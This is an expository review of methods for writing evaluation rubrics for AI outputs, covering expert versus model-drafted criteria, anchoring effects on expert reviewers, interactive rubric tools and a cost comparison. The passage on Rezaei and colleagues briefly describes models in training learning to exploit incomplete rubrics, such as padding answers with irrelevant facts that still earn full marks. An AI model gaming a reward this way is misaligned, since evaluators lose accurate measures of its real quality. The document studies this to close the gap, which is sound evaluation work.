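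Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on ten reports matched those of human annotators 91.75% of the time when the criteria included the expected content. OpenAI's research agent met 89% of the presentation criteria but only 40% of those on information recall, a gap that a coarser rubric might have hidden.

That agent had the highest overall score in the original test, 45.4%. Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard lists a top score of 56.1% on a slightly smaller version of the test, with 130 tasks. Li and colleagues interpret the original scores as evidence of a substantial gap between AI systems and human experts. But the source articles score highly by design because the criteria came from them. Another expert's article on the same question might also miss many of the 71 criteria, and Li and colleagues don't report testing one.

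A rubric drawn from several articles would depend less on one author's choices. *RubricAtlas* (2026) collects the analyses that recur across expert reports of the same type. It then checks whether a new report completes those analyses, but not yet whether its arguments are valid. The only human check was the first author's audit of a sample.

Li and colleagues don't compare their criteria with rubrics that experts or a model wrote alone, so their benchmark shows that the method is practical but not that it gives more accurate scores. The closest evidence on accuracy is from *DEER*, where expert guidance brought the judges' scores closer to those of human experts.

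### Models draft and experts edit

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the rubrics that Rubricon generates. They say this still saves "enormous" time compared with writing rubrics from scratch, but they give no measurement. They also say it is an open question how people and models can best collaborate.

In studies of related labeling tasks, a model's suggestions saved time in one but not in another. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts labeled interview paragraphs by topic, covering 225 words per minute with suggested labels and 96 without them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled quotes from community conversations, and suggestions didn't make them faster. On one set of quotes, they averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds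 with them, although some of the extra time went to rating the suggestions.

Both studies found that people tended to adopt the suggestions. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, experts agreed with 44% of the model's labels when they worked without suggestions and 71% when they saw the labels first. An evaluator who compares a model's draft rubrics with expert-edited versions of them could overestimate the model because of this tendency.

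An earlier stage of that study is closer to rubric writing, because the experts had to decide which topics mattered. Two of them started from a model's list and mostly grouped or removed its topics instead of adding new ones. They ended with 12 topics, while the two who worked without the list ended with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five that the model had missed entirely, such as civil society advocacy and policing. Two people per group is too few to conclude much from the difference in length, but the first pair's edits suggest that experts reviewing a model's rubric may trim it without adding what it missed.

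An expert editor should be good at catching errors in a draft but may miss what it leaves out. A solicitor would quickly correct a criterion that gave landlords 90 days to protect a deposit, but might not notice that the draft never mentioned the penalty. Sharma and colleagues excluded model drafts from *ResearchRubrics* because of this anchoring. A sensible precaution is to have the expert list the essential requirements before opening the draft. None of these studies tests that precaution or compares expert-edited drafts with rubrics experts wrote from scratch.

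### Experts write and models look for gaps

The expert can instead go first, setting the priorities before a model makes suggestions. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train a model in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They were concerned that a fixed rubric can't cover everything a model will learn to do for points. In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks.

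During training, one method compares eight pairs of responses to each prompt. In each pair, one response comes from the current version of the model being trained and the other from an earlier version. o3-mini lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and merges duplicates. This adds about eight criteria, which count toward the reward alongside the human-written ones.

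The mathematical argument for adding criteria is simple. Let *U* be the score a response would get, before dividing by the maximum, if the rubric included every relevant criterion, and let *R* be its score under the incomplete rubric. If the existing criteria and weights are right, the error can't exceed the total weight of the missing criteria:

$$|U - R| \le \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{missing}} |w_k|$$

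Rezaei and colleagues derive a similar limit for the error in each training update. If the missing criteria are worth 5 points in total and the model finds one worth 3, the largest possible error in the score falls from 5 to 2. This holds only if the new criterion is relevant and has the right weight, because an irrelevant criterion adds error.

Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, was trained with different sets of criteria. The first two columns of results show scores on new prompts with human-written rubrics. AlpacaEval is a separate test in which a judge compares the model's answers with another model's.

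| Criteria used in training | General prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Model-written | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written plus model additions | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Human-written criteria beat model-written ones on seven of the study's nine measures. Part of that advantage may come from the test itself, because people wrote both the training and test rubrics to the same guidelines. On AlpacaEval, the lead of the human-written criteria disappears after adjusting for length, so longer answers may explain it. The model's additions still gave a 2.4-point gain after that adjustment.

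The model-written rubrics came from o3-mini, which is now old, and current models might do better. Rezaei and colleagues also don't report adding the new criteria to a model-written rubric, so it isn't clear how much the combination's results depend on starting with a human-written one.

Examining one response at a time gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.1%, and comparing two worked better. The instructions also require o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the responses, not on its own knowledge. That should reduce invented requirements, but it limits what the model can find. If both answers to the tenant omit the penalty, comparing them won't reveal the omission. If one gives a limit of 30 days and the other 90, comparing them will reveal the difference but not which limit is correct.

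An evaluator who uses this method to score AI systems should add the new criteria before scoring begins and have an expert approve them.

### Users refine their own criteria

Sometimes the person who needs the scores is also the best judge of what to reward. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps such users write rubrics. A language model scores the user's draft against a "rubric-of-rubrics", which covers whether the criteria fit the task, the levels are distinct and the wording is descriptive. Users can ask why the draft got its score, why it didn't score higher, and what a better version would look like. If they accept the suggested version, which takes one click, the model has written much of the rubric.

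Bai and colleagues asked 36 university students to write rubrics for advertisements and student speeches. One group used iRULER, a second saw scores without explanations, and a third got only an overall score and general comments. A model gave the iRULER group's finished rubrics an average score of 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for the second group and 78.4 for the third. The model graded with the same rubric-of-rubrics that had guided the iRULER group, but a model that graded without it also put that group first. Two English tutors checked the model's scores for essays but not for rubrics. The groups didn't differ significantly in how long they took.

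In a separate trial, six people wrote a rubric and immediately applied it to a text. One noticed that the criterion for organization was also affecting grammar, and decided to narrow it. Another found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the text at the same time.

This kind of refinement can reveal when a rubric doesn't match what its user wants, but it helps little with facts the user doesn't know. Bai and colleagues compared iRULER only with other feedback tools, not with rubrics written by experts or by a model alone.

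AutoChecklist, a software library by Zhou and Tan, lets users save, edit and reuse model-written checklists. One of its methods has people and models describe their thoughts as they evaluate examples, then turns those remarks into checklist questions. On 100 news summaries, these checklists agreed with expert ratings more closely than CheckEval's did on three of four qualities, but less closely on fluency. CheckEval also combines human and model work, because people choose the qualities to evaluate. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether either method beats a checklist written only by people or only by models.

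Zhou and Tan also used checklists to predict whether peer reviewers would change their ratings after reading authors' replies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a checklist based on three qualities from earlier research scored 0.668, and checklists that a model wrote directly scored 0.587. The test covered only 100 replies, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What would each option cost?

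Suppose an evaluator needs rubrics for 1,000 tasks, with 20 criteria each. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the trade-off works:

- Experts cost $100 an hour. They need 15 minutes to write a criterion and 3 minutes to review one. The cost of using the model is negligible.
- In expert-written rubrics, 2% of criteria are wrong and each rubric misses two important requirements.
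- In model drafts, 10% of criteria are wrong and each rubric misses four important requirements.
- A reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong criteria but adds only 25% of the missing requirements.

| Option | Expert hours | Cost | Wrong criteria left | Missing requirements left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write every rubric | 5,000 | $500,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Model drafts, experts review every rubric | 1,000 | $100,000 | 400 | 3,000 |
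| Model drafts, experts review 10% | 100 | $10,000 | 1,840 | 3,900 |

Having experts review every model-written draft costs a fifth as much as having them write every rubric, and it leaves the same number of wrong criteria. But it leaves 1,000 more omissions, because reviewers are better at correcting wrong criteria than at noticing missing ones. If each expert first spent 20 minutes listing the essential requirements, the cost would rise to about $133,000. If that doubled the share of omissions they caught to 50%, 2,000 would remain, the same as in the expert-written rubrics.

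The savings depend heavily on how long review takes. If an expert had to look up a statute or guideline for most criteria and needed 10 minutes for each, reviewing every draft would cost about $333,000. Writing could also take longer than 15 minutes per criterion. At *ResearchRubrics*' rate of roughly an hour, the expert-written rubrics would cost $2 million.

Reviewing a 10% sample is mainly useful for measuring the quality of the drafts. It corrects few errors directly, since 900 rubrics remain unchecked. In 100 randomly chosen rubrics, the reviewers would find 160 wrong criteria out of 2,000, or 8%, slightly below the true rate of 10% because they would miss some. They might also find that half the errors have the same cause, such as outdated legal limits. The evaluator could then give the model the current limits, have it redraft all the rubrics, and review a new random sample to see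 whether the error rate had fallen.
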